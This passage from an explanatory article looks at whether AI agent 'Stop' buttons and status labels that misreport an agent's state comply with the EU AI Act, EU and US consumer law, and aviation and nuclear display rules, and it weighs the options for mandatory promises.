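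The same regulation strengthened a rule about suppliers, and breaking it can now lead to a fine. The rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies its models or tools, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In a high-risk version of the refund case, the software company could use such an agreement to get a reliable way to look up payments. The rule exempts free and open-source tools, which include many agent frameworks, so a provider that builds on one may have no supplier it can hold to account.

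### Would a Stop button that only resets the display comply?

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so any answer is an interpretation of the text, not settled law. Suppose a recruiter uses an agent that screens applicants and emails rejections. The recruiter sees that the agent has misread the criteria and presses Stop. The screen shows "Stopped", but the agent sends 40 more rejections.

On its most natural reading, Article 14 requires a way to interrupt the system, so this button, which interrupts only the display, doesn't comply. The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, similarly interprets the provision as requiring a mechanism to deactivate the system, an associated procedure, or both.

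The provider's best defense is that Article 14 also allows "a similar procedure". If the provider instructs recruiters to cut off the agent's email access in an emergency, and that works, it could argue that the button is unnecessary. But a recruiter who has just read "Stopped" has no reason to start an emergency procedure. The false label also makes it harder to monitor the system and notice malfunctions, which Article 14 requires separately.

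A button that prevents new emails but lets the current one finish is harder to judge. Article 14 probably allows this, since halting in a safe state can mean completing a step, and the article doesn't require the system to undo what it has already done. The article also doesn't expressly require the screen to report that last email, though the monitoring requirement supports doing so.

A European standard may give a more precise answer. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft that the German standards body published in August, covers human oversight and was open for public comment until October 7. The draft's table of contents lists a clause on "Safe state transition". If the EU formally adopts the final version, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The clause could then matter more to engineers than the wording of the Act.

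### Consumer law on misleading statements

The AI Act leaves existing consumer protection rules in place (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These rules already apply to products that the Act's high-risk duties don't cover, including an inbox assistant bought for personal use.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits businesses from misleading consumers before, during or after a sale. A misleading practice gives false information, or is likely to deceive the average consumer, about matters such as a product's main characteristics. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made, such as buying or keeping a product or exercising a contractual right.

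In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's single mistake could be a misleading practice, even though it was unintentional, affected only one person and concerned a date the customer could have checked. The cable company UPC had told a customer the wrong end date for a subscription, which led the customer to pay for an extra period.

Applying this to AI displays again takes interpretation. An advertisement that promises "stop the assistant at any time" is probably misleading if Stop only resets the screen, because people may buy the product for that feature. A false "Payment cancelled" could also be misleading if it leads a customer to miss the deadline for disputing the payment. A false "Stopped" that only discourages someone from checking a folder is less clearly connected to a transactional decision. The directive doesn't protect the shop's employee in the refund case, because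 it covers only consumers.

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. Walking away from an agent that is still running is conduct regarding a product, so this test may cover a false "Stopped" status more easily than the EU's does. A practice can also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, but many state laws let them bring similar claims.

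Consumer law usually takes effect after the harm, and it gives a cautious company a reason to remove promises from its advertising. But a company that removed them would still be making a statement every time its product displayed "Stopped".

### Display rules in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators have gone further, requiring manufacturers to show that crews can use the equipment safely before an aircraft design is approved. The US rule for large aircraft, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires clear and unambiguous information, predictable equipment behavior and a way for the crew to intervene. Where safe operation depends on it, the crew must also be able to see the effects of their own actions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the rule to reduce errors caused by design and help crews catch their own mistakes,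 according to FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The agency's guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), follows its European counterpart.

US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review nuclear plant control rooms using the agency's published design guidelines, NUREG-0700. The 2020 edition distinguishes demand status, which shows what someone has commanded equipment to do, from actual status. Displays should show actual status when the task requires it, and always make clear which of the two they are showing. Such a label would have exposed the problem with the valve light at Three Mile Island. The current edition, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), made only minor updates to the section on displays.

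Several of these requirements have direct equivalents in AI products:

| Rule or guideline | Equivalent in an AI product |
|---|---|
| Distinguish a command from its result (nuclear) | "Stop requested" and "Stopped" are different labels |
| Add the time when users need to know how current information is (nuclear) | "Last confirmed 40 seconds ago" |
| Give an obvious reminder that a display is frozen (nuclear) | A notice that the list of steps has stopped updating |
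| Let the crew see the effects of their actions (aviation) | "15 messages deleted after you pressed Stop" |
| Show that equipment works individually and in combination (aviation) | The harness maker tests Stop with the real payment service |

The last row is especially useful for products with several suppliers. In the refund case, the harness and the payment service could each work as designed but together produce a false label.

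Other parts of these rules don't apply to AI products as easily. The aviation rule assumes a qualified crew trained on the equipment, while anyone can start using an AI assistant without training. Makers of AI products can't rely on training to explain a confusing label, which is a reason to make their displays plainer. The aviation rule also requires predictable behavior, which nobody can guarantee for a language model's choices. A harness maker can still guarantee what the Stop button does and what "Stopped" means.

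An AI product will sometimes have to show "unknown", because a harness maker can't put a sensor inside a bank's systems the way a plant's owner can fit one to a valve. Approval before release is also much harder to apply to software that changes weekly than to an aircraft that stays in service for decades. Most mistakes by an inbox assistant do far less damage than a reactor accident, so inspecting the assistant as closely as a reactor would be hard to justify.

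### Should these promises be mandatory?

One position is that the law should set a few minimum promises for every product that can spend money, delete data or send messages. The best argument for this is that users can't tell whether a "Stopped" label is true, so the market doesn't reward companies for getting it right. A false label even has an advantage because it appears sooner. With a legal minimum, companies that pay to confirm that the system has stopped would no longer be at a disadvantage to companies that skip this check.

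The main objection is that lawmakers are slow and may write rules for products that no longer exist. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards and national authorities weren't ready, and it acknowledged that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. That burden would be hardest on small companies. A law can reduce the risk of becoming outdated by specifying results instead of mechanisms, as the aviation rule does. A rule such as "Don't report an action as cancelled until you know it won't happen" would apply equally well to a new kind of agent, but someone would still have to decide what counts as knowing and check compliance.

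Another position is that each deployer should choose which promises to make and publish them. A coding tool may need strong guarantees about the Stop button, while a research assistant that only reads web pages can do without them. Customers can test a published promise and enforce it through contracts or consumer law, and the deployer can revise it when the product changes.

The objection is that companies will choose promises that are easy to keep, the least careful companies will make none, and few users would read the promises. A standard list of headings would help, because a company would have to write "We do not promise this" beside any guarantee it declined to give. Reviewers and business customers could then compare products.

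A third position is that companies should promise nothing beyond fixing bugs. Agents change weekly, and engineers who have to preserve a formal guarantee may delay improvements, including safety fixes. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list many display fixes that no law required. If most false labels waste only a little time, quick repairs may help users more than formal promises would.

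However, companies can repair only the faults they know about, and a user who believes a false label doesn't report it. This may be why Khan found no complaints about actions that ran during a pending approval. Repairs can also be slow, as with Cursor's Stop button. And without a stated promise, users and companies may disagree about what counts as a bug, as a Cursor user and the company's staff did over changes made after Stop.

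Frequent product changes are also a reason to keep the meaning of a few labels fixed. Users can adapt to a new layout, but they can't be expected to check every week whether "Stopped" still means the work has ended. A narrow legal minimum could cover that label, approvals and reports of irreversible actions, while companies chose their own promises for everything else. They could still redesign most of the product, but they would have to retest those functions with every release that might affect them.
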